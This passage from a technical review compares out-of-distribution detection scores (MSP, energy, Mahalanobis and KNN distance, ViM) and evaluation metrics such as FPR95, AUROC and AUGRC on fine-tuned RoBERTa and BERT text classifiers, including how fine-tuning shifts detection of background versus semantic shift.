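$$0.95\,(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - 0.05 f$$

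A score with an FPR95 of 30 percent can therefore have any AUROC from 66.5 to 98.5 percent. In the worked example, with the 18 other headlines scoring above 7.1, the headline scores higher than the foreign text in 191 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 95.5 percent.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank two scores differently when the scores' ROC curves cross. On the texture photographs used by Liu and colleagues, for example, energy had the lower FPR95 but MSP had the higher AUROC. AUROC gives equal weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that rejects half of all familiar texts. AUROC is most useful for comparing scores before the operator has decided how much familiar text the system may reject. After that, the error at the chosen recall is more relevant.

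AUROC stays the same if the positive class is swapped or the mix of ID and OOD texts changes, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on both. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of rejected texts that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD texts that the detector rejects. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. In the worked example it is 90 percent. If the test set had 200 headlines instead of 20, with each headline score appearing ten times, AUPR would fall to 60 percent, while FPR95 and AUROC would stay at 30 and 95.5 percent.

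The benchmark of Baran and colleagues, which uses ID as the positive class for AUPR, shows the effect on real data. MSP separated ID headlines from tweets with an AUROC of 74.8 percent and an AUPR of 97.3, and from headlines on new topics with an AUROC of 74.2 and an AUPR of 71.7. Nearly all of the gap in AUPR comes from the sizes of the test sets, because the same 39,688 ID headlines were tested against 3,184 tweets and against 48,522 headlines on new topics. A detector that ranked texts at random would get an AUPR of about 93 percent on the tweets. KL-matching, a score that compares a text's probabilities with the typical probabilities of each class, got an AUPR of 90.9 percent on the tweets with an AUROC of 54.0, close to chance.

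AUPR is therefore comparable only between tests with the same mix. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues use one OOD example for every five ID examples in all their experiments. AUPR with OOD as the positive class is the better guide when OOD texts are rare, provided that the test set has about the same mix as the real traffic. It also gives more weight to the texts with the highest OOD scores. The CNN on CLINC150 had a higher AUROC with Mahalanobis distance than with MSP but a lower AUPR, 76.2 against 80.8 percent. This fits the earlier sign that some ID requests have very large Mahalanobis distances in the CNN.

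### Counting wrong labels as well

For an operator who mainly wants correct labels, a mislabelled headline is as bad as a labelled film review, and risk-coverage measures count both as errors. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of risk. Selective risk divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted inputs, and generalised risk divides them by the number of all inputs. Averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and averaging generalised risk gives AUGRC. Lower is better for both.

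AURC penalises confident errors heavily. At low coverage the system accepts only a few inputs, so a single error among them produces a high selective risk. In a list of 20 inputs sorted from the highest score down, an error in first place adds 5.4 times as much to AURC as an error in 11th place, but only twice as much to AUGRC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them.

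In one case AURC scored the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking as better, because the other method had made a handful of very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. The worst errors on CLINC150 also came from mislabelled requests, and AURC would give those errors extra weight.

AUGRC has a simple formula. Let $a$ be the share of inputs that the classifier handles correctly, and let $\text{AUROC}_f$ be the probability that a correct case outscores a failure. Then

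$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Post-hoc scores do not change the classifier's labels, so $a$ is the same for all of them on a given test set, and AUGRC ranks them exactly as $\text{AUROC}_f$ does. This ranking can differ from that of the ordinary AUROC for OOD detection, because ID texts that the classifier mislabels count as failures.

Suppose a test set has 900 ID texts, of which the classifier labels 810 correctly, and 100 OOD texts. Score A ranks every OOD text below every ID text but does not separate mislabelled ID texts from correctly labelled ones. Score B ranks correctly labelled texts above OOD texts 90 percent of the time, and above mislabelled ID texts just as often, but does not separate OOD texts from mislabelled ones. For OOD detection, A has an AUROC of 100 percent and B has 86 percent. But A's AUGRC is 5.5 percent and B's is 3.3 percent,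 and lower is better, so B is the better choice for an operator who wants correct labels. Energy and MSP differed in this way, though less sharply, in Xia and Bouganis's experiment on photographs.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compare OOD images only with ID images that the classifier labels correctly, so that flagging ordinary mistakes doesn't improve a score's result. They test the detection of misclassified ID images separately. Scores computed from the probabilities, including MSP, were the best at finding misclassified images. With a convolutional network, scores that use the geometry of the embeddings did better on images far from the training data. They tuned every method's settings for the lowest AUGRC on validation data, and caution that other methods might have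 performed best under a different measure.

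## Benchmark results by type of shift

FPR95 usually varies more between pairs of datasets than between scores. Baran and colleagues tested eight scores on news classifiers. KNN distance wrongly accepted 0.2 percent of film reviews but 73.9 percent of headlines on new topics, and none of the other seven scores had an FPR95 below 70 percent on those headlines.

### The datasets

Most text benchmarks reuse a few public collections. The table describes five of them, with the average lengths that Baran and colleagues measured.

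| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Category | HuffPost headlines, 2012 to 2022 | 42 topics | 10 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to online discussion groups | 20 subjects | 219 to 407, depending on the subject area |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 10 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 231 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews of businesses | Positive, negative | 133 |

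Holding out some classes of a collection gives a semantic shift, and pairing two of the sentiment datasets gives a background shift.

*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) contains 210,294 headlines, labelled with the categories HuffPost published them under. Several categories overlap, such as "Wellness" and "Healthy Living", or "Arts", "Arts & Culture" and "Culture & Arts". Baran and colleagues merged the most similar categories, which left 17, then trained on the seven most common and used headlines from the other ten as OOD data. They trained each of their newsgroup classifiers to distinguish the four or five groups within one subject area.

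The sentiment datasets use the same labels but define them differently. IMDB includes only reviews rated at least seven or at most four out of ten. Yelp counts a three-star review as positive.

CLINC150, the collection of requests to a virtual assistant, comes with its own OOD texts. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid crowd workers to write the requests. Some OOD requests are failed attempts at one of the 150 intents, and the rest answer prompts on subjects from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69 percent of the requests written for these prompts fell outside the 150 intents, so the researchers had to check them. ID and OOD requests have the same style. For example, "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is ID, and "create a contact labeled mom" is OOD.

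With a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), Larson and colleagues' BERT classifier labelled 96.2 percent of ID requests correctly but caught only 52.3 percent of OOD requests. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa classifiers later caught 87.5 percent with MSP at 95 percent recall. The better model explains only part of this gain, because Larson and colleagues chose the threshold with the best overall score on a validation set of 3,000 ID and 100 OOD requests. That imbalance favours a threshold that accepts almost everything.

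### Eight scores on the same classifiers

Baran and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa on seven ID sets, with five random seeds for each, which gave 35 classifiers. Besides MSP, energy, KNN distance, ViM and KL-matching, they computed three other scores on each one:

- GradNorm uses the size of the gradient in the classification layer.
- ReAct cuts off unusually high activations before computing the score.
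- DICE keeps only a selected subset of the weights.

They did not test Mahalanobis distance. They left each score's settings at the values recommended in its original paper, and most of those papers were about images.

The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. A score unrelated to familiarity would get 95.

| Trained on | OOD texts | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 7 topics | News, 10 new topics | 82.3 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
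| | Tweets | 77.3 | 55.7 | 34.4 | 57.8 |
| | SST-2 | 61.3 | 35.8 | 22.1 | 23.7 |
| | Yelp | 21.5 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 63.3 |
| | IMDB | 19.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 86.5 |
| | Nine other languages | 29.3 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| Computer newsgroups | Politics | 55.9 | 20.9 | 17.3 | 7.2 |
| | Sports | 61.4 | 30.8 | 29.6 | 14.1 |
| Politics newsgroups | Computer | 38.4 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 9.4 |
| | Sports | 55.8 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 16.2 |
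| Sports newsgroups | Computer | 27.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| | Politics | 30.5 | 21.0 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| | Yelp | 92.3 | 92.8 | 15.1 | 8.2 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 77.7 | 79.6 | 88.3 | 79.0 |
| | Yelp | 84.5 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 83.7 | 83.5 | 74.9 | 62.4 |
| | SST-2 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The four scores missing from the table add little. ReAct stayed within one point of energy on every pair. GradNorm did better than MSP on all the news and newsgroup pairs and worse on all six sentiment pairs. DICE accepted more than 95 percent of the OOD texts on 16 of the 18 pairs, which is worse than chance. Settings chosen for image networks may be the cause.

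KL-matching was never clearly better than MSP. Oddly, with IMDB as ID and Yelp as OOD, both had an FPR95 of 92.3 percent, but KL-matching had an AUROC of 32.0 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for MSP. This is probably because KL-matching gives higher scores to texts whose top probability is close to the average for the class. It therefore scores the least confident texts lowest, as MSP does, but it also lowers the scores of the most confident ones, which are more often ID.

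### Texts from another task

The earliest evaluations of fine-tuned models took their OOD texts from other tasks. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and tested MSP on newsgroup posts, sentences from translation data and sentence pairs from inference tasks. AUROC averaged 54 percent for a word-count model, 49 for a recurrent network, 88 for BERT and 89 for RoBERTa. On the newsgroup posts, the word-count model had an AUROC of 17 percent, so it was usually more confident about a newsgroup post than about a film review sentence.

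A year later, Zhou, Liu and Chen compared four scores on RoBERTa-large in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*. They used SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, a set of questions sorted into six types. The FPR95 results below, in percent, are for classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning and are averaged over the OOD sets from other tasks.

| Trained on | Classes | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine similarity |
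|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| IMDB | 2 | 40.6 | 49.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| TREC-10 | 6 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 30.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

The two embedding-based scores had the lowest errors on all four training sets. Energy had half the error of MSP with 20 classes but slightly more with six, so having several classes does not guarantee that energy will beat MSP. In the benchmark of Baran and colleagues, energy beat MSP on every text from outside the news domain when the classifier had seven news topics. KNN distance did better than energy and accepted at most 2.2 percent of the full-length reviews and foreign-language texts.

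### New subjects from the same source

Energy does much better than MSP when the OOD texts are newsgroup posts on a new subject. Across Baran and colleagues' six newsgroup pairs, FPR95 averaged 45.0 percent for MSP, 24.7 percent for energy, 22.5 percent for KNN distance and 10.3 percent for ViM. ViM had the lowest FPR95 on all six pairs, so the part of the embedding that doesn't affect the logits carried useful information about the subject.

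MSP's error also rose as classifier accuracy fell. The sports classifier was 97.5 percent accurate, and MSP accepted 29 percent of its OOD posts on average. The politics classifier was 94.7 percent accurate with an error of 47 percent, and the computer classifier was 89.2 percent accurate with an error of 59 percent. One explanation is that a classifier that often splits probability between its own classes gives many ID posts low maximum probabilities, which lowers the threshold and lets more OOD posts through. However, three classifiers with different OOD sets are weak evidence, and ViM's errors did not follow accuracy.

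Headlines on held-out topics were much harder to detect, and every score accepted more than seven in ten of them as in-distribution. The news classifier was only 82.4 percent accurate on its own topics. The held-out headlines come from the same site as the training headlines and have the same length, and editors also file similar stories under different headings.

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues estimated how separable such headlines are by training a simple "oracle" classifier on word counts from both ID texts and OOD texts, which no post-hoc score gets to see. With headlines from the five largest HuffPost categories as ID and the other 36 as OOD, the oracle's AUROC was only 72.0 percent, below the 78.9 percent of plain MSP. For Wikipedia entries on held-out subjects, the oracle reached 99.6 percent and MSP 88.8. The word counts of a ten-word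 headline are a weak guide to whether its category was in the training data. Some errors also have no good fix because the categories overlap. If "Wellness" was among the five training categories, as its size suggests, then every story under "Healthy Living" counted as OOD.

Zhou and colleagues found an equally large gap between held-out classes and texts from other tasks. They removed one class at random from 20 Newsgroups, trained on the other 19 and used the removed class as OOD data. The FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance was 7.3 percent for texts from other tasks and 74.1 percent for the held-out class, while that of MSP went from 30.5 to 80.7 percent. On TREC-10, Mahalanobis distance went from 2.7 to 56.1 percent and no longer had a real advantage over MSP. A single missing newsgroup can have close neighbours among the remaining 19. Baran and colleagues removed whole subject areas, which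 probably explains why their newsgroup results look so much better.

### The same task from another source

MSP and energy perform almost equally on the sentiment datasets, as expected from the two-class derivation. Across the six pairs, their FPR95 differs by at most 3 points, and energy never has the higher AUROC. However, Zhou and colleagues found energy 9 points worse than MSP on IMDB.

With energy or softmax confidence, classifiers trained on IMDB accepted more than 92 percent of Yelp reviews as in-distribution, close to the 95 percent of a random score. With KNN distance and ViM, the same classifiers accepted 15.1 and 8.2 percent. The embeddings therefore differed between film and business reviews, but this difference had hardly any effect on the logits.

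Arora and colleagues explain this by arguing that background features do not depend on the label, so they cancel when an ideal classifier works out the probability of each label. To test the idea, they compared MSP with perplexity, which does not use the classifier. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the ID texts and measured its perplexity, which is high when the model predicts a text's words badly. This requires a second model, so it is not a post-hoc score. On the six sentiment pairs, perplexity had AUROCs of 78 to 99 percent and MSP had 58 to 86. On held-out news topics, MSP did better, with 78.9 percent against 60.2 for perplexity.

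MSP's results on background shift vary widely between experiments. Two studies, one by Arora and colleagues and one by Baran and colleagues, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and tested MSP on the same six sentiment pairs. For a classifier trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB, the AUROC was 61.8 percent in the first study and 79.5 percent in the second. For one trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, it was 57.5 and 75.7 percent. Arora and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 and used twice the learning rate. The test texts also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap.

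Zhou and colleagues left out the pairing of SST-2 and IMDB because they require OOD texts to belong to none of the trained classes, and a film-review classifier can label both datasets.

### Text length and word order

Length alone almost perfectly separates some of these datasets. Arora and colleagues scored texts by their total log-probability under the language model instead of the average per word. With IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD, the AUROC was close to zero, because a whole review almost always has a lower total probability than a single sentence. Their word-count oracle separated all six sentiment pairs with an AUROC of at least 99.8 percent. A distance score that separates IMDB from SST-2 may therefore reflect length or format, and might do much worse on book reviews of the same length as the film reviews.

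The direction of the change in length also matters. With KNN distance, a classifier trained on long Yelp reviews accepted 3.8 percent of the short SST-2 sentences, while one trained on SST-2 accepted 81.0 percent of Yelp reviews and 88.3 percent of IMDB reviews. With the other three scores, the SST-2 classifier accepted at least 77 percent of each review set. Short training texts alone do not cause this, because KNN distance worked well on reviews when the training texts were headlines. Unlike the headlines, SST-2 shares its task with both review sets and its subject with IMDB.

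ViM accepted most of the long reviews as in-distribution when Baran and colleagues trained on headlines. Its FPR95 was 23.7 percent on SST-2 sentences, which are as short as the headlines, but 57.8 percent on tweets of 30 words, 63.3 percent on Yelp reviews and 86.5 percent on IMDB reviews. It did far worse than MSP on both review sets. The energy score accepted only 2.4 percent of the IMDB reviews. ViM subtracts a penalty for the embedding's residual from the energy score, so the penalty must have been smaller for the long reviews than for the headlines near the threshold. ViM's AUROC on IMDB was still 90.6 percent, so the problem is much less visible in AUROC. Baran and colleagues warn that ViM is probably sensitive to long OOD texts after training on short ones.

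Baran and colleagues also shuffled together the words of all the headlines in each category and split them into strings of the original lengths. At a threshold that accepts 95 percent of real headlines, MSP accepted 91.3 percent of the shuffled strings made from the training topics, energy 89.0, ViM 88.9 and KNN distance 85.7. They conclude that the fine-tuned model still tends to treat a text as a bag of words. These scores are therefore unlikely to catch most garbled input, such as text from a faulty document scanner.

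### Number of classes and number of examples

More trained classes can make detection harder. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, trained RoBERTa on subsets of the CLINC150 intents, with ten examples of each. Detection got worse as they added intents. Going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the distance between an OOD request and the nearest class mean by 20 percent, and using all 150 reduced it by 37 percent. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that the AUROC of MSP rose on news when they moved categories from the ID set to the OOD set.

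Talur and colleagues also tested the scores with little training data. The table gives the average AUROC in percent over 20 runs with five training examples per class. They used the same datasets as Podolskiy and colleagues, with five of the seven SNIPS intents as in-distribution in each run.

| Dataset | Training texts | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis with shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
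| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |

Standard Mahalanobis distance is the best score on the full versions of these datasets, but it falls behind MSP when there are few training texts, because the covariance matrix is poorly estimated. Talur and colleagues tested classifiers trained on five examples of each ROSTD class. FPR95 was 75.4 percent when they estimated the matrix from 60 texts and 4.9 percent when they estimated it from all 30,000. The embeddings were therefore good enough to detect out-of-distribution texts, and estimating the matrix from about 400 texts gave most of the improvement in AUROC.

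Shrinkage repairs much of the damage without more data. It mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{768}\,I$$

Talur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. Every direction then has some variance, so the matrix has an inverse. The corrected distance is the best of the four scores on three datasets, but it leads energy by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs on all three.

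### Random seeds and wrong labels

Classifiers that differ only in the random seed can have nearly the same accuracy but very different detection errors. The accuracy of the five news classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The FPR95 of MSP on IMDB reviews averaged 19.6 percent across them with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so MSP probably let through almost none of the reviews on some classifiers and a large share on others. KNN distance had an average FPR95 of 0.2 percent on the same classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The spread matters as much as the mean because an operator deploys only one classifier. With five runs, the mean for MSP is also uncertain by about 8 points.

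Wrong labels in the test set limit how low FPR95 can go. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 OOD requests in CLINC150 actually matched one of the intents. A perfect detector at 95 percent recall would accept 19 of them, for an FPR95 of 1.9 percent. Such errors hardly affect a comparison between FPR95 values of 80 and 70 percent, but RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 7.3 percent on this dataset, and 1.9 points would be about a quarter of that. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, cites evidence of label errors in text corpora too, and a finding by Northcutt and colleagues that correcting test labels can change how models rank on leaderboards.

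### Newer evaluations

Later work on fine-tuned classifiers, including the large benchmark by Darrin and colleagues, mostly confirms that embedding distances outperform logit-based scores. Broad comparisons for text remain scarce. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that most detection methods target vision tasks and that many of them need a classifier.

Results are worse in two recent evaluations on other kinds of text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that established scores, including MSP and energy, underperform on toxicity detection, sentiment classification and reward models, which rate a language model's answers during its training. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), KNN distance on text embeddings again beat Mahalanobis distance on toxicity benchmarks, with AUROCs of 77 to 84 percent against 62 to 73. But at 95 percent recall, KNN distance had a false positive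 rate of 81 to 94 percent, and Mahalanobis distance had a rate of at least 95 percent, which is no better than chance.

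## How fine-tuning changes what the scores detect

Nearly all the results so far come from fine-tuned classifiers. Mahalanobis and KNN distance can also be computed without fine-tuning, because they only require embeddings of the training texts, which a pre-trained model already produces. MSP and energy need a classification head, so they cannot be computed on the pre-trained model alone. In separate 2023 papers, Chen and colleagues and Uppaal and colleagues compared the same distance scores on RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed FPR95 by tens of points, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the kind of shift.

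### One cluster or many

Pre-trained RoBERTa places all the posts of 20 Newsgroups close together. Uppaal and colleagues measured angles between embeddings and found that the class means were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a post lay on average 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own newsgroup, so the newsgroups overlap almost completely. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data), the class means were 90 degrees apart and posts lay 24 degrees from their own mean. After ten epochs, posts lay 14 degrees from their own mean, which is still farther than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning thus pulls the texts of a class together only relative to the gaps between classes.

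When the training texts form a single compact cluster, text from another source tends to land outside it, but a post from the same source on an unseen subject lands inside. Once fine-tuning has given each class its own region, with wide gaps between them, a post on an unseen subject can fall into a gap and stand out. However, a text from another source that fits one of the classes, such as a book review given to a film-review classifier, can now land inside a class region.

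Fine-tuning also weakens features that do not help predict the label. If every training text is a headline, knowing that a text is a headline does not help predict its topic, so the loss does not reward keeping that information. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this. They assume that the training data come from one domain, that the features marking the domain are independent of those marking the class, and that training keeps as little information about the input as it can while still predicting the label. Under these assumptions, the embedding contains no information about the domain features. Real training does not discard information this completely, and they acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly.

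Mahalanobis distance becomes less sensitive to a feature when fine-tuning shrinks that feature but not the unrelated variation in the same direction. If fine-tuning shrank the whole direction tenfold for all texts, the distance would stay the same, because it divides every direction by its variance. Suppose one direction of the embedding reflects text length, with a standard deviation of 1 among headlines, plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. A long film review lies 10 units from the headline average, so this direction adds $10^2/(1^2+0.5^2) = 80$ to its squared distance. If fine-tuning shrinks only the length part tenfold, the contribution falls to $1^2/(0.1^2+0.5^2) = 3.8$. With 768 dimensions, the squared distances of Gaussian ID texts have a standard deviation of about 39, so an increase of 80 is noticeable but an increase of 3.8 is not.

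### Eight pairs, before and after

Chen and colleagues built eight pairs of ID and OOD sets, four for each type of shift. For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB, and tweets with Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, using each set as the OOD set for the other. For semantic shift, they held out topics from the News Category headlines and AG News, and used the OOD requests included in ROSTD and CLINC150. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for five epochs with five random seeds. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent.

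| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.9 | 56.9 |
| Energy | 89.1 | 54.2 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned embeddings | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| KNN, fine-tuned embeddings | 81.0 | 32.8 |
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained embeddings | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| KNN, pre-trained embeddings | 28.7 | 63.9 |
| Perplexity of a GPT-2 model trained on the ID texts | 65.8 | 93.4 |

Replacing Mahalanobis distance with KNN distance hardly changes the results on fine-tuned embeddings. Replacing the fine-tuned network with the pre-trained one lowers the Mahalanobis error by 51 points under background shift and raises it by 37 points under semantic shift. All eight individual pairs show the same pattern, though the size of the effect varies a lot. The last column shows GNOME, which Chen and colleagues made by combining the Mahalanobis distances from the two networks.

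| ID texts | OOD texts | Mahalanobis, pre-trained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5 | 47.8 | 8.2 |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 44.4 | 88.5 | 53.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 73.7 | 96.3 | 85.9 |
| News Category, 5 topics | Other topics | 90.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |
| AG News, 4 topics | Other topics | 87.6 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
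| ROSTD | Its OOD requests | 31.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| CLINC150 | Its OOD requests | 73.3 | 12.3 | 14.9 |

The near-zero errors on the film reviews are probably due largely to text length, which alone nearly separates SST-2 from IMDB. Tweets and Wikipedia comments differ less in length, averaging 17 and 68 tokens, and the pre-trained model accepted 44 and 74 percent of the out-of-distribution texts in those comparisons. Under semantic shift, the fine-tuned average is 33.9 percent, but results vary by dataset. The error is low on the two intent datasets, while on the two news datasets more than half of the texts on unseen topics are still accepted.

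The trade-off also held for BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. With fine-tuned embeddings, the error on semantic shift was between 33 and 35 percent for all three models. With pre-trained embeddings, the error on background shift was 29.9 percent for RoBERTa-base but 60.6 percent for BERT-base and 58.7 percent for RoBERTa-large. Chen and colleagues attribute RoBERTa-base's lead over BERT to its more diverse pre-training text, but that cannot explain why RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base.

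The pre-trained model does poorly on unseen classes partly because it uses the marker token's vector as the embedding. Averaging all the token vectors of the first and last layers instead cut the error on semantic shift from 70.7 to 47.5 percent, but raised the error on background shift from 29.9 to 36.0 percent. Fine-tuned embeddings were still better on semantic shift, but their advantage shrank from 37 points to 14.

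### Does fine-tuning remove the features?

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's embeddings to predict some property of the text. If a probe succeeds, the embeddings contain information about that property. The team saved RoBERTa at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2 and probed each version for sentence length and word order. The word-order probe predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. During fine-tuning, accuracy on sentiment rose, while accuracy on both probes and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. The trends were similar on the other background-shift datasets.

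That fits the explanation, but any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Changing the training is a better test. If fine-tuning hurts by overwriting pre-trained features, methods that protect those features should reduce the harm. Chen and colleagues tried three such methods and measured the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance.

| Training | Background shift | Semantic shift |
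|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam, an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Ten times the learning rate for the head | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Head alone first, then the whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |
| No fine-tuning | 29.9 | 70.7 |

All three methods moved the background-shift error in the predicted direction. Training the head first closed about 40 percent of the gap to the pre-trained model but worsened results on semantic shift by 8 points. The other two had little effect.

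A fourth variant is harder to fit into this account. Zhou and colleagues proposed adding a margin loss to fine-tuning, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes at least a set distance apart. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, this loss lowered the error on background shift from 81.0 to 51.7 percent, although tighter class clusters might be expected to lose more background information. It raised the error on semantic shift by only 4 points. Uppaal and colleagues tested a related contrastive loss, which did raise the error as expected, from 61.8 to 80.0 percent with IMDB as ID and SST-2 as OOD. The means of the two sentiment classes ended up 168 degrees apart, nearly opposite. The effect evidently depends on details of the loss that are missing from the simple account.

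### Near-perfect detection, and a reversal

The title of the paper by Uppaal and colleagues asks whether fine-tuning is needed, and for one kind of OOD text their answer is no. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for ten epochs in three ways:

- with the usual cross-entropy loss;
- with three extra epochs of masked-word training on the ID texts beforehand;
- with the contrastive loss added.

One comparison used 20 Newsgroups as ID and seven datasets from other tasks as OOD. With pre-trained embeddings, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0.0 percent on six of the OOD sets and 1.2 percent on IMDB. One of those six was RTE, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether one sentence follows from another. On RTE, the best of the three fine-tuned models had an FPR95 of 24.8 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for cross-entropy alone and 35.2 percent with extra masked-word training. With IMDB as ID and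 SST-2 as OOD, FPR95 rose from 0.4 percent before fine-tuning to 61.8 percent after it.

They also split the News Category headlines into two sets of topics, keeping overlapping categories on the same side. On this split, fine-tuning improved detection, reversing the earlier result. Mahalanobis distance on pre-trained embeddings accepted 93.9 percent of the headlines on unseen topics, about what a random score would accept. Fine-tuning reduced this to 46.7 percent, and reduced the rate for KNN distance from 84.5 to 46.5 percent.

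These numbers also depend on which layer supplies the embedding. RoBERTa's standard head has an extra dense layer before the one that produces the logits, and Zhou and colleagues took their embeddings after that dense layer. Uppaal and colleagues took theirs before it, because using the later embeddings raised the cross-entropy model's error on RTE from 28.5 to 37.3 percent. Layers closer to the output seem to keep less information about the source.

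Uppaal and colleagues ran most of their settings only once. The gaps between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models are far too large for this to matter, but a difference of a few points between two ways of fine-tuning could easily be chance.

### When topic and source change together

The two papers agree that fine-tuning helps detection when new classes come from the same source and hurts it when the classes stay the same but the source changes. They also agree that it hurts when 20 Newsgroups is tested against texts from other tasks, where both the topic and the source change. In that test, Chen and colleagues got an average FPR95 of 0.01 percent with pre-trained Mahalanobis distance and 15.8 percent with the fine-tuned version.

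Uppaal and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are near-perfect detectors whenever the domain changes, but Chen and colleagues got a much less clear-cut result from the same kind of test with SST-2 as the ID set. Both columns show the average FPR95, in percent, over texts from other tasks.

| Detector | 20 Newsgroups as ID | SST-2 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained | 0.01 | 35.8 |
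| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 15.8 | 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with the margin loss | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| GNOME | 0.01 | 26.0 |

With SST-2, the best single detector used a model fine-tuned with the margin loss, but ordinary fine-tuning was still worse than none. The papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both find that ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning hurts detection when topic and source change together. The SST-2 results do contradict the claim that, in this situation, the pre-trained model is nearly perfect and no fine-tuned model does better.

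Text length may explain part of the difference. Newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, while the five OOD collections that Chen and colleagues used with both ID sets average between 10 and 48. SST-2 sentences average 19, so length is much less useful for telling them apart from the OOD texts. In the tests by Uppaal and colleagues where the source changed, the ID texts were always newsgroup posts or full film reviews, both long. Length cannot explain all of the difference, since the pre-trained model also separated newsgroup posts almost perfectly from IMDB reviews, which are also long. For operators with short ID texts, such as headlines or chat messages, the SST-2 column is probably the better guide.

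### Stopping early, or training only the head

If fine-tuning gradually removes useful features, a developer might do less of it. Uppaal and colleagues recorded accuracy and detection error after each epoch. These are their figures in percent for cross-entropy fine-tuning, where epoch 0 is the pre-trained model. They differ from the main comparison only in the last Mahalanobis figure, which is 47.9 instead of 46.7.

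| ID and OOD texts | Epoch | ID accuracy | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | – |
| | 1 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 68.7 |
| | 10 | 85.8 | 28.5 | 68.4 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0 | 50.0 | 0.4 | – |
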